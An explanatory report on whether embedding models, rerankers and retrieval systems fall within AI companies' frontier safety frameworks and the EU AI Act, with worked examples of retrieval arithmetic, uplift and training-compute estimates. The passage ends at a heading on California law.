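# Do Embedding Models and Retrieval Systems Belong Inside Frontier AI Risk Thresholds?

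## What are embedders, rerankers and retrievers, and what is a frontier risk threshold?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Their developers, and some governments, set capability thresholds for them. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. These thresholds were written with text-generating models in mind, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots. Such models often work from documents chosen by a search system, which may contain AI models that don't generate text. An embedding model, or embedder, turns a text into a list of numbers, and a reranker gives a document a score. Whether components like these belong inside the thresholds depends first on what they do.

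### One question, start to finish

Nemotron-3-Embed-8B is an embedder that led a multilingual retrieval leaderboard in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026), the chip maker, demonstrates it with a harmless question: how can someone reduce exposure to pollen during allergy season? A health service might want a chatbot to answer such questions from its own leaflets. Engineers usually build this with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

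The operator does most of the work before anyone asks a question. They gather the leaflets into a corpus and cut them into short passages called chunks. The embedder then turns each chunk into one embedding, which for Nemotron is a list of 4,096 numbers. The operator stores the embeddings in an index that allows a fast search for near neighbours.

When the question arrives, the same embedder turns it into another 4,096 numbers. The retriever compares these with the stored embeddings and returns the k closest chunks, where k might be 5 or 100. A reranker then scores those chunks against the question more carefully and reorders them. The system pastes the best few into the prompt of the generator, a large language model, which uses them to write the answer. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this sequence as classical RAG, with reranking as a later refinement. In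 medicine, the system in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) answers questions using the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises on clinical care in England.

The parts can come from different companies. Cohere, an AI company, sells generators, embedders and rerankers as separate products, and its rerankers work on top of whatever search system the customer already has. The company that trained an embedder may therefore know nothing about the corpus or generator a customer uses with it.

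### Closeness as an angle

"Closest" usually means highest cosine similarity. Treat each embedding as an arrow; the cosine similarity of a query q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adding the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

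Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the pollen question have the embedding (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and invent three documents:

| Document | Embedding | Dot product with (3, 4) | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on avoiding pollen | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 5 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Symptoms of eczema | (10, 0) | 30 + 0 = 30 | 10 | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |
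| Python code for sorting | (−4, 3) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 5 | 0 / 25 = 0 |

The eczema leaflet has the largest dot product only because its arrow is long. Dividing by the lengths corrects for that. Nemotron scales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the dot product and cosine similarity are equal. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the pollen question scored 0.80 against a passage of pollen advice, 0.11 against one on eczema, and roughly zero against two pieces of Python code.

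Researchers often judge a retriever by its recall at k, the share of all the relevant documents in the corpus that appear among the first k results. If four leaflets deal with pollen and three of them are in the top ten, recall at 10 is 0.75. When each query has exactly one right answer, recall at 1 is how often that answer comes first. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall at 1 of 62.9% for Google's embedder at finding the photograph that matched a caption in MSCOCO, a standard image collection. Recall doesn't measure how a generator uses the results, and a generator can still misstate what a leaflet says after the retriever has found it.

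### Reading apart and reading together

An embedder encodes the question and each document separately, so the operator can encode the whole corpus in advance. The usual reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the question and one document as a single text, so every word of the question can affect how the model processes every word of the document. This gives better judgements of relevance, but the operator can store nothing for reuse because the result for each document changes with the question.

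A cross-encoder needs one full run of the model for every document it scores, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, so a corpus of a million chunks would take a million runs per question. The embedder needs one run for the question, plus a quick comparison of numbers. Operators therefore narrow down the documents first with a method that takes less computation. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), keyword search finds 100 candidates and a cross-encoder picks the best ten.

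Squeezing a document into one list of numbers has a mathematical price as well. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers (d) an embedding needs if some query must exist for every possible set of k documents out of n, with each wanted document scoring at least 2γ above every unwanted one. They proved that

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

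where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, sets of 100 need at least 425 numbers and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. Gemini Embedding 2 outputs 3,072. The practical requirement is higher still: when the researchers tuned the vectors directly on the test, 100 documents and sets of two took more than 18 numbers, where the formula gives a minimum of 4. Few users will ever want every possible combination, so the limit bites mainly on queries that join unrelated conditions. Weller and colleagues suggest cross-encoders as one way round it.

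### Keywords and agents

A retriever doesn't need an embedder. Keyword search matches the words themselves. BM25, its long-standing standard method, ranks documents higher when they use the query's words often, and gives extra weight to words that are rare in the corpus. A keyword search for "pollen" would miss a leaflet on hay fever that never contains the word, while an embedder would probably place the leaflet close to the query. Keyword search does better with exact names and codes. Hybrid systems run both searches and merge the two rankings, which helps because, as *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) points out, the two methods often find different relevant documents.

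In classical RAG, the user's question goes to the retriever once, whereas an agent decides what to search for. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as "models using tools in loops". The language model issues a query, reads the results, identifies what is missing and tries different queries until it has enough information. For instance, the agent in *A-RAG* (2026) can choose between an embedding search that returns five chunks by default and a keyword search that matches short terms literally.

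A strong agent can sometimes replace an embedder with plain text search, which matters to anyone regulating embedders alone. Li and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the hard research questions of the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. It answered 80.0% correctly using only ordinary command-line tools for searching and reading files, compared with 69.0% using a search tool built on an 8-billion-parameter embedder. Sen and colleagues found more mixed results on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight into the model's context, keyword search beat embedding search for every combination of model and surrounding software, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the results went into a file that the model had to open, embedding search won in five of ten combinations.

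### How a text generator becomes an embedder

Early embedders had little to do with chatbots. *ATEB* (Han, Palma Gomez et al., 2025) traces their history from word2vec, which gave each word its own embedding in 2013, through BERT, a model that encodes text, to the first embedders trained from GPT models in 2022. Many leading embedders are now adapted from text generators. Nemotron-3-Embed-8B began as Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, and Gemini Embedding 2 began as Gemini.

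A generator predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so each token can draw only on the ones before it. To convert a generator into an embedder, developers commonly start by lifting this restriction so that each token can draw on the whole text. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) describes doing this in every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Next, developers need the model to produce one vector instead of a stream of words. For Gemini Embedding 2, Google averages the model's internal vectors for all the tokens and passes the average through a final layer that produces the 3,072 numbers. Alibaba's researchers instead kept the left-to-right reading and used the internal vector at a marker that closes the text (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025).

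Further training does the rest. In contrastive training, each example consists of a query q, a relevant document d⁺ and some irrelevant documents d⁻, and the developers adjust the model to reduce a loss which in its simplest form is

loss = −log [ e^(sim(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( e^(sim(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over the irrelevant documents, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss penalizes irrelevant documents that score close to the relevant one. With τ = 0.1, the three documents above give a loss of about 0.03, because the pollen leaflet scores well above the others. If the eczema leaflet had scored 0.90 instead of 0.60, the loss would be 0.44, and training would push the two leaflets' scores apart. Zhang and colleagues trained first on about 150 million pairs written by another Qwen model, then on about 12 million better pairs.

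It is harder to say how much of the original model survives this. Shanbhogue and colleagues write that their embedder builds on the knowledge already in Gemini's parameters. But a model that generates better text does not automatically make a better embedder. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports that the larger of two models predicted text better but was worse at separating relevant from irrelevant texts until contrastive training put it slightly ahead. Han and colleagues tested two embedders on seven tasks that involved ranking chatbot answers by human preference. Guessing would score 75%, and the embedders scored between 72.8% and 80.5%. Those models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for embedders made from Gemini. It does suggest that a generator and the embedder made from it cannot simply share a danger rating.

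Rerankers have similar origins, and some are even closer to text generators. Zhang and colleagues put the query and a document into a language model's prompt, ask whether the document meets the request, and compute the score from how likely the model finds "yes" as the next word compared with "no". Such a reranker is in effect a text generator that computes probabilities for its first word but doesn't write it. Lin and colleagues showed that rerankers don't have to be built from an existing model. They trained competitive ones from scratch, mostly on a handful of graphics processors.

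### Thresholds, uplift and elicitation

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a capability threshold as a specific ability that is relevant to a threat scenario and would pose unacceptable risk without effective safeguards. Compute thresholds are instead based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure but a poorer guide to danger.

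The Forum found that its members' biological thresholds share one basic idea. A model or system crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to get, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. OpenAI's version also covers known chemical threats. Crossing the threshold is a signal for the developer to assess the model further or strengthen its safeguards. It does not mean that a weapon will follow, since anyone trying to build one would still need materials and a laboratory.

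The comparison in that threshold is called uplift. It is how much a tool raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, relative to what they could do without it. Evaluators can measure it with a trial, usually on a safe stand-in for the real task. If 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 8 of 40 in a control group succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. Much depends on what the control group may use. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023. Both baselines include search engines, and so already include ordinary retrieval. A retriever therefore adds uplift only to the extent that it finds more than those search tools, or finds it faster.

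Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get the best performance out of a model, so that a low score reflects the model's limits and not a poor test. It includes better prompts, extra computing time, software built around the model, special versions that refuse less, and tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* warns that a model with internet access and other tools will perform differently from the same model without them, and that a model that fails a test today may pass it with tools released later. Evaluators still usually test one model at a time, so a retriever used as a tool can change the result of a capability test without being evaluated itself.

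Capability thresholds concern what a model can help someone do, so it is unclear how they apply to embedders, rerankers and retrievers. The embedder turns the pollen question into 4,096 numbers, which an allergy sufferer could not act on, and the reranker adds only a score. The retriever returns a leaflet that someone else wrote. The kinds of help that worry the Forum are specialised knowledge, troubleshooting and step-by-step instruction. A retriever writes none of these, although a document it finds may contain all of them. It helps only through a person or a generator that reads its results.

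## How do AI companies' safety frameworks treat these components?

AI developers publish their capability thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, last revised in February 2026, grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024. Cohere (2025) published its framework under the same commitments. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere do not mention embedders or rerankers in their rules on scope, thresholds and testing, and none of them lists retrieval as something to test. How the frameworks treat these components therefore depends on wording that the companies wrote with other systems in mind.

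### Which models count

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to frontier AI models. It defines these as models that are trained on a large data set, show significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and have "high-impact capabilities", a term Google leaves undefined. The definition does not depend on the kind of output a model produces.

Gemini Embedding 2 meets part of this definition. It accepts text, images, video, audio and documents in more than 100 languages. On the product page, Google reports scores for finding documents and video clips, and for finding text in response to speech. The model's average score on a set of code tasks is 84.0, up from 76.0 for Google's earlier text embedder. It is debatable whether these tasks are distinctive, since they all come down to comparing vectors. But Google adds that a frontier model's "agentic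 and reasoning-based general capabilities" come close to or exceed those of its other models. An embedder can't plan, act or work through a problem, so this condition probably excludes it.

Google's framework treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. Gemini Embedding 2 began as Gemini, so one could argue that the framework covers it as a version of a frontier model, although Google doesn't name the parent model on the product page. Even then, Google would have to assess it fully only if it had meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believed that the change could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. An embedder gains retrieval ability but can no longer answer questions, so the change seems unlikely to undermine those reasons.

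Google decides whether a version has changed enough from its origin, size, modality (the kinds of data it handles) and scores on general benchmarks. An embedder's origin would link it to Gemini, but the embedder could not write the answers that most general benchmarks require. Google also says it may apply the same check to models that are not on the frontier. The existing text therefore allows Google to examine an embedder but does not require it.

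Google's public documentation gives little sign of whether it has compared its embedding models with its frontier thresholds. In late November 2026, the index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which are short accounts of how the company designed and evaluated its models, had 28 entries under Gemini, including image and audio models but no embedder. Two smaller embedders, EmbeddingGemma and EmbeddingGemma 2, had cards under Gemma, Google's family of open models. Google may have run safety tests on Gemini Embedding 2 without publishing a card, and the existence of a card for EmbeddingGemma doesn't show that Google compared that model with its thresholds.

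OpenAI bases the scope of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on potential danger rather than model type. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. Its examples are frontier models, agents that extend the limits of what AI can do, significant changes to how OpenAI offers a model, and smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

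By this test, an embedder is covered only if someone can explain how it might cross a threshold. That case is slightly stronger because OpenAI describes its biological and chemical category as including "access to expert knowledge", which a good search tool also provides. But the lower of the category's two thresholds, called High, requires the model to help novices enough that they can create a known threat, and the list of numbers an embedder produces doesn't do this. OpenAI also says that a model it fine-tunes or distils from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly. Most embedders made from such a model would probably be exempt. OpenAI doesn't say what should happen to an embedder made from a model that has already crossed High.

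These rules may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold.

OpenAI also has a second document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026. It takes its scope from Californian and European law, so it covers an embedder only if those laws do. Microsoft likewise screens any model that counts as a frontier model under the laws of the EU, California or New York.

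Microsoft also has its own rule of screening any model that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. Turning a generator into an embedder normally takes far less. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 embedders on roughly 162 million pairs, which would come to 0.16 trillion tokens at a generous 1,000 tokens per pair. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of that would be 5 trillion, about thirty times what the embedders used.

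Microsoft screens models with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning, tool use and software engineering, which it treats as early signs of dangerous abilities. An embedder would fail these benchmarks however well it searched, because it can't write an answer, so the screening would reveal little about it. Models outside the framework still come under Microsoft's general AI governance programme.

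Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the broadest wording. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current on 2 December. Its biological and chemical thresholds refer to "AI systems", which could include a generator together with its search tools. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover all its publicly deployed models. Read literally, this would include any embedder Anthropic released, however weak. Anthropic probably did not intend this, and it expects to analyse similar models as a group. Including an embedder in a Risk Report would require Anthropic to discuss its risks, but would not mean that the embedder had crossed a threshold.

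### What testers attach to the model

The case for including retrieval in these frameworks is stronger when it is treated as a tool for testing a generator. Microsoft goes furthest here, since testers trying to bring out a model's full abilities may connect it to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" on the dangerous capability in question. This wording favours including a search tool if it raises the score. Microsoft also wants testers to use the level of resources that a real attacker would have in the relevant scenario.

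Google tests its models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people are likely to build with them. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools or take several steps. RAG is a common way to use a language model, so it would be odd to leave it out, but Google lets its testers decide which augmentations are appropriate. Elsewhere in the framework, Google expects any great acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

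OpenAI tests with the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available, using a version of the model that rarely refuses. Its threshold for Critical cyber capability, the highest level, explicitly refers to a "tool-augmented model". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) judged that Astra meets this threshold because, "with the right tools and access", the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI considered the model and its tools together, but gave the Critical rating to the model. If a retriever caused a generator to meet a threshold, a company would probably do the same, applying the extra safeguards to the generator and giving the retriever no rating of its own.

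Anthropic promises capability evaluations for every model in a Risk Report but doesn't specify which tools the model should have during them. It also recommends that developers across the industry argue that people will not become much more likely to cause catastrophic harm through "product surfaces", presumably the apps and interfaces through which they use a model. An argument about an app that searches the web has to take that search into account, so this recommendation could indirectly cover retrieval.

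None of the companies specifies which retriever testers should use or which corpus it should search. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, a tester who gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the embedder-based tool instead of command-line search would have underestimated the model by eleven points. Searching a private collection of technical reports might also produce a very different result from searching the open web. A phrase like "best available scaffolds" favours the strongest tool, but testers have to know which tool that is.

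### How the thresholds value search

Two frameworks come close to describing what a retriever does, and both place it at their lowest level. OpenAI divides biological and chemical capability into three tiers. A model in Tier 1 gives "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, or offers minor help to experts. OpenAI's examples include a model that identifies relevant scientific literature. Microsoft rates a model low-risk if it either doesn't respond to weapons queries or responds with information that is already public.

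This is a reasonable starting point, since a retriever that finds a published document creates no new knowledge. But some public documents are much harder to find than others. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 include detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. A sufficiently good retriever could provide some of that information, although the same tier also requires help with troubleshooting, which needs a generator or a human expert. Microsoft's low rating also doesn't fit a retriever that searches a private corpus, such as a company's internal laboratory reports. The danger would then lie mainly in the documents and in who could search them.

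The baseline for uplift also determines whether a company counts better search as added risk or as something already available. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. Google compares its models with a world "without generative AI" and sets no date. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

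For example, suppose 8 of 40 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task with the search tools of 2021, 10 of 40 complete it with a search engine built on a 2026 embedder, and 12 of 40 complete it with a chatbot that uses the new search engine. Against OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, the chatbot's uplift is ten percentage points, half of which comes from better search. Under Google's wording, the new search engine could belong in the baseline because an embedder generates nothing, and the uplift would then be five points. Microsoft would reach the same figure if the search engine was already on the market. Better retrieval therefore brings a model closer to OpenAI's threshold, but under the other two definitions it can raise the baseline instead.

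Google's footnote excludes generative AI from the comparison group and leaves everything else in, including embedders. This wording makes it harder to count embedders as a source of uplift under Google's framework, though Google may have meant only the ordinary internet.

### When a new retriever calls for a new test

Someone can give a generator a better search tool without changing the generator itself. Of the written triggers for a new assessment, OpenAI's fits this case best. Its Preparedness Framework applies again when "significant new features" mean that an existing report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Adding web search to a model that had none could qualify, but replacing one embedder with a slightly better one probably would not. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it watches for new techniques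 and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

Microsoft repeats its screening at least every six months to pick up improvements made after training, "including fine-tuning and tooling". A new retriever is a kind of tooling, so this schedule would give Microsoft a regular chance to notice its effect. But the screening benchmarks measure general abilities, so the scores might barely change if a new retriever helped only with finding specialised documents. Microsoft also repeats the deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, and its examples concern fine-tuning.

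Google and Anthropic tie their triggers for safety reviews to the model. Google checks new versions of a model, which wouldn't include an unchanged Gemini with a new search index. But it also monitors models after release, and can run its tests more often if progress is reducing its safety margin. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It probably wouldn't cover a better search tool for an existing Claude model until the next regular Risk Report, and even then it doesn't explicitly require a new evaluation.

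All these triggers also require the developer to know about the change. A generator's developer may never learn which embedder or corpus a customer has connected to it, so regular retests with the best public search tools would catch more than a rule based on the developer's own product changes.

### The Cohere case

Cohere sells embedders and rerankers under the names Embed and Rerank. Its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, published in February 2025, names neither product. Cohere's announcement page still offered this first version in early December 2026.

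Cohere's framework describes capabilities in terms of what large language models write. It begins its account of risk by explaining that these models generate text and code and can "ground their output in context" to make it more relevant. This is the closest the framework comes to discussing RAG, and it presents grounding as a benefit. Cohere then sorts the risks into malicious use, such as generating material for cybercrime, and harmful outputs in ordinary use.

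Cohere's framework rates four example harms by likelihood and severity: discriminatory summaries of job applicants' CVs, insecure code, sexual material involving children, and malware. In each example, a generator writes the harmful content. But a system can discriminate against applicants without generating text. If a recruiter used a reranker to order the CVs, a biased ranking could keep an applicant from getting the job. Cohere's own rerankers produce rankings, so a lack of possible harms can't explain why they are missing from the list of risks.

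Cohere promotes search as one use of its models. Its customers search financial information and find answers in company policies across several languages. Cohere also recognises that "the data the models are connected to" affects how risks arise, which is why a corpus matters, but it doesn't turn this into a test. When customers run the models on their own premises, Cohere can't see their data, so it wouldn't know what an embedding model there was searching. It leaves those customers responsible for monitoring.

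Cohere also declines to set thresholds for catastrophic risk. It argues that the research behind them is immature, and that studies of biological risk have failed to compare language models systematically with other ways of finding information, such as the internet. That criticism makes search tools more important to the evidence, because they are the natural baseline for judging language models. Cohere doesn't propose to include its own search products in such comparisons. It focuses on risks that people can already observe or measure.

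Cohere uses what it calls a "bright line" instead of thresholds. A model may launch if tests show no significant regression from earlier versions in performance or security. This rule would not catch a new embedder that was much better at finding dangerous documents, because that would count as an improvement. BOLD, the only safety benchmark Cohere names, measures bias in open-ended text generation, so it can't be run on an embedder. Some of the other safeguards, including access controls and penetration testing by outside testers, could apply to any kind of model.

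Cohere has no frontier threshold, so the question of whether an embedder belongs inside one has no direct answer in its case. In the table below, "silent" means that a company doesn't mention the matter in its rules on scope, thresholds and testing. The rest of each entry gives the nearest clause and what it implies.

| Framework | Is a standalone embedder covered? | Do tests include retrieval? | Does a new retriever trigger a new test? |
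|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Silent. The definition of a frontier model probably excludes it, but Google may check other models. | Silent. Tests use scaffolding and "other augmentations". | Silent. The triggers concern new versions of the model. |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Silent. Covered only if it could plausibly reach a threshold. | Silent. Tests use the best available scaffolds, and one threshold names a tool-augmented model. | Silent. A major change could count as a "significant new feature". |
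| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Silent. Depends on Californian and EU definitions. | Silent. One cyber tier names a tool-augmented model. | Silent. |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Silent. Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models, which would include one. | Silent. Thresholds refer to "AI systems". | Silent. An extra analysis follows a significantly more capable model. |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Silent. Depends on legal definitions and a rule for very large fine-tunes. | Silent. Testers may connect whichever tools and plugins work best. | Silent. Screening every six months takes account of "tooling". |
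| Cohere, February 2025 | Silent. Describes the capabilities of large language models only. | Silent. | Silent. New models must show no significant regression. |

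## How do laws treat them?

OpenAI's compliance framework and part of Microsoft's apply to whatever models the law covers. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 mentions embedders or rerankers. The EU comes closest to settling whether they are covered, because the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, looks partly at what a model can generate. American laws and bills rely on the amount of training compute and a general description of the model.

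### Europe's generation test

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. All of them must document the model, explain its abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. This upper level is the nearest thing in EU law to a company's capability threshold. A model normally enters it when its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can add models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Only general-purpose models can be included, so an embedding model that isn't general-purpose falls outside the upper level even if it is dangerous.

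Under the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies can't easily check that, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a simpler test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A text embedder outputs only a list of numbers, so it can't generate any of these.

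The Commission chose language because models that generate it can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and it believes no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It included image and video generators, despite their narrower range, because they can produce many kinds of visual content. This reasoning only partly fits embedders, because an embedder made from a language model keeps some of that model's knowledge but can't put that knowledge, or a chain of reasoning, into words. The test therefore selects models that can output their knowledge in a form people can use.

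The Commission also gives examples of models that fall outside the definition, most of them trained with 10^24 operations. Models that only play chess or simulate the weather fail the generation test and are also narrow. A model that only transcribes speech passes the test because it writes text, but the Commission excludes it because it does one kind of job. The same goes for models that only sharpen images or compose songs. None of the examples is an embedder. An embedder also fails the generation test, but it is less obviously narrow than a chess program. The benchmark collection that Zhang and colleagues used for Alibaba's Qwen3 embedders has more than 500 tasks, including classifying, clustering and finding texts, in over 250 languages.

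That breadth could matter, because the test is only an indication. A model that fails it can still be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it is general enough to meet the Act's own definition. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give some support for including large embedding models. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and have learned from large amounts of data by self-supervision, such as predicting the next word. It doesn't require them to generate anything, and recital 99 calls large generative models only a "typical example". An embedder with 8 billion parameters, made from a language model, arguably fits recital 98. However, the Commission based its test on both recitals and still required generation.

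A company that sells an embedder can reasonably rely on the test, but it has no guarantee. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule". The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Commission originally proposed a broader and firmer test, with a line of 10^22 operations and a presumption that companies would have to rebut, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

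### The arithmetic for the Qwen3 embedders

For many language models, the amount of computation in training is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a convenient example, because Alibaba publishes the model and explains how it was made from a Qwen3 language model with 8 billion parameters. The remaining figure is the number of training tokens. Among the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. This is probably Qwen3-0.6B, the parent of Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 embedder. If the larger model read the same 36 trillion tokens, its training took

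6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations

This is 17 times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The result doesn't depend much on the guess, since 2.1 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for all three sizes of embedder. For the conversion into an embedder, it uses the earlier estimate of 162 million text pairs at 1,000 tokens each.

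| Embedder | Operations to train the parent | Operations to convert it | Total compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5.8 × 10^20 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 8.7 times |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^21 | 17 times |

All three embedders pass the compute test but fail the generation test. They pass the first only because the compute used to train their parent models counts. Converting the largest embedder from its parent took less than a tenth of the operations the test requires. All three are far below the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes a model to be among the most capable.

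The total includes the parent's training because the Commission counts all computation that directly updated the model's parameters, beginning with the original large training run. For the 10^25 threshold, it also counts the training behind any existing weights that a developer starts from. But developers can leave out a parent's training if they used the parent only for distillation, in which a new model learns from the parent's outputs. Two embedders with similar abilities could therefore have very different totals, depending on how their developers made them.

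Rerankers are a harder case than embedders. Alibaba started its Qwen3 rerankers from language models of the same three sizes, so they pass the compute test too. They still compute next-word probabilities, so a strict reader could say they can generate language. Like the transcription model, they would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because Alibaba trained them only to judge relevance.

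### One model or two?

The generation test assumes that an embedder is a separate model, but the guidelines also support treating it as part of the model it was built from. The Commission counts whatever a provider does to a model after the large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Read literally, this makes Qwen3-Embedding-8B a later stage of Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter language model, and Gemini Embedding 2 a later stage of Gemini. It would then not matter that these embedders can't generate text, because the models they belong to can.

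Providers must keep a general-purpose model's documentation up to date throughout the model's life, and must continuously assess a model with systemic risk. Under this reading, if the version of Gemini behind Google's embedder carries systemic risk, Google would have to consider the embedder when it assesses Gemini. The Commission was probably thinking of successive versions of a chatbot, and it doesn't discuss conversions that remove the ability to write. Still, this is the strongest argument that EU risk rules already apply to some embedders.

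The argument works only when the same company makes the generator and the embedder. NVIDIA, for example, built Nemotron-3-Embed-8B from a model by the French company Mistral. Under the guidelines, an outside company like NVIDIA becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is a modification that used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its framework.

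As under Microsoft's rule, converting a model into an embedder normally takes far less computation than that limit. If the outside company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. A conversion like Alibaba's would use about a quarter of the smaller limit. Nemotron-3-Embed-8B therefore almost certainly doesn't make NVIDIA the provider of a general-purpose model, but Google may have duties for an embedder it made in much the same way.

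The one-third rule is based on the expectation that large changes to a model take large amounts of computation. Embedders are a counterexample, because developers can completely change what a model is for with less than one percent of the original computation. This change removes abilities that regulators worry about, so this gap in the rule may do little harm. But the same gap would apply to a company that made an embedder exceptionally good at finding dangerous documents.

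### What EU rules say about tools

A retriever attached to a generator adds nothing to the compute total that the generator's provider must count. The Commission lets providers leave out even auxiliary models that help with training, such as models that score a generator's answers, and there is less reason to include a search tool connected afterwards. A generator can therefore get a much better retriever without moving closer to the 10^25 threshold.

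Tools can still affect how the Commission judges a model's abilities. A provider whose model has crossed the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission strongly advises such providers to describe anything else that may affect the model's capabilities, including "expected tool use". A company would struggle to claim that its model was weak if it planned to sell it with a search tool that made it strong.

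The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts completed in July 2025, has more detailed testing rules. Providers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to test with scaffolding and tools that match the model's expected use, and to match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. A provider that offers its model with web search should therefore test it with web search. The Code is firmer than most of the companies' own wording because it ties the choice of tools to how people will use the model. This requirement would still be hard to apply to a private corpus that the provider has never seen.

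The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and banned apps that create fake nude images of people. Neither change affects the status of embedders or the distinction between general-purpose models and other models.

### California's "generality of output"

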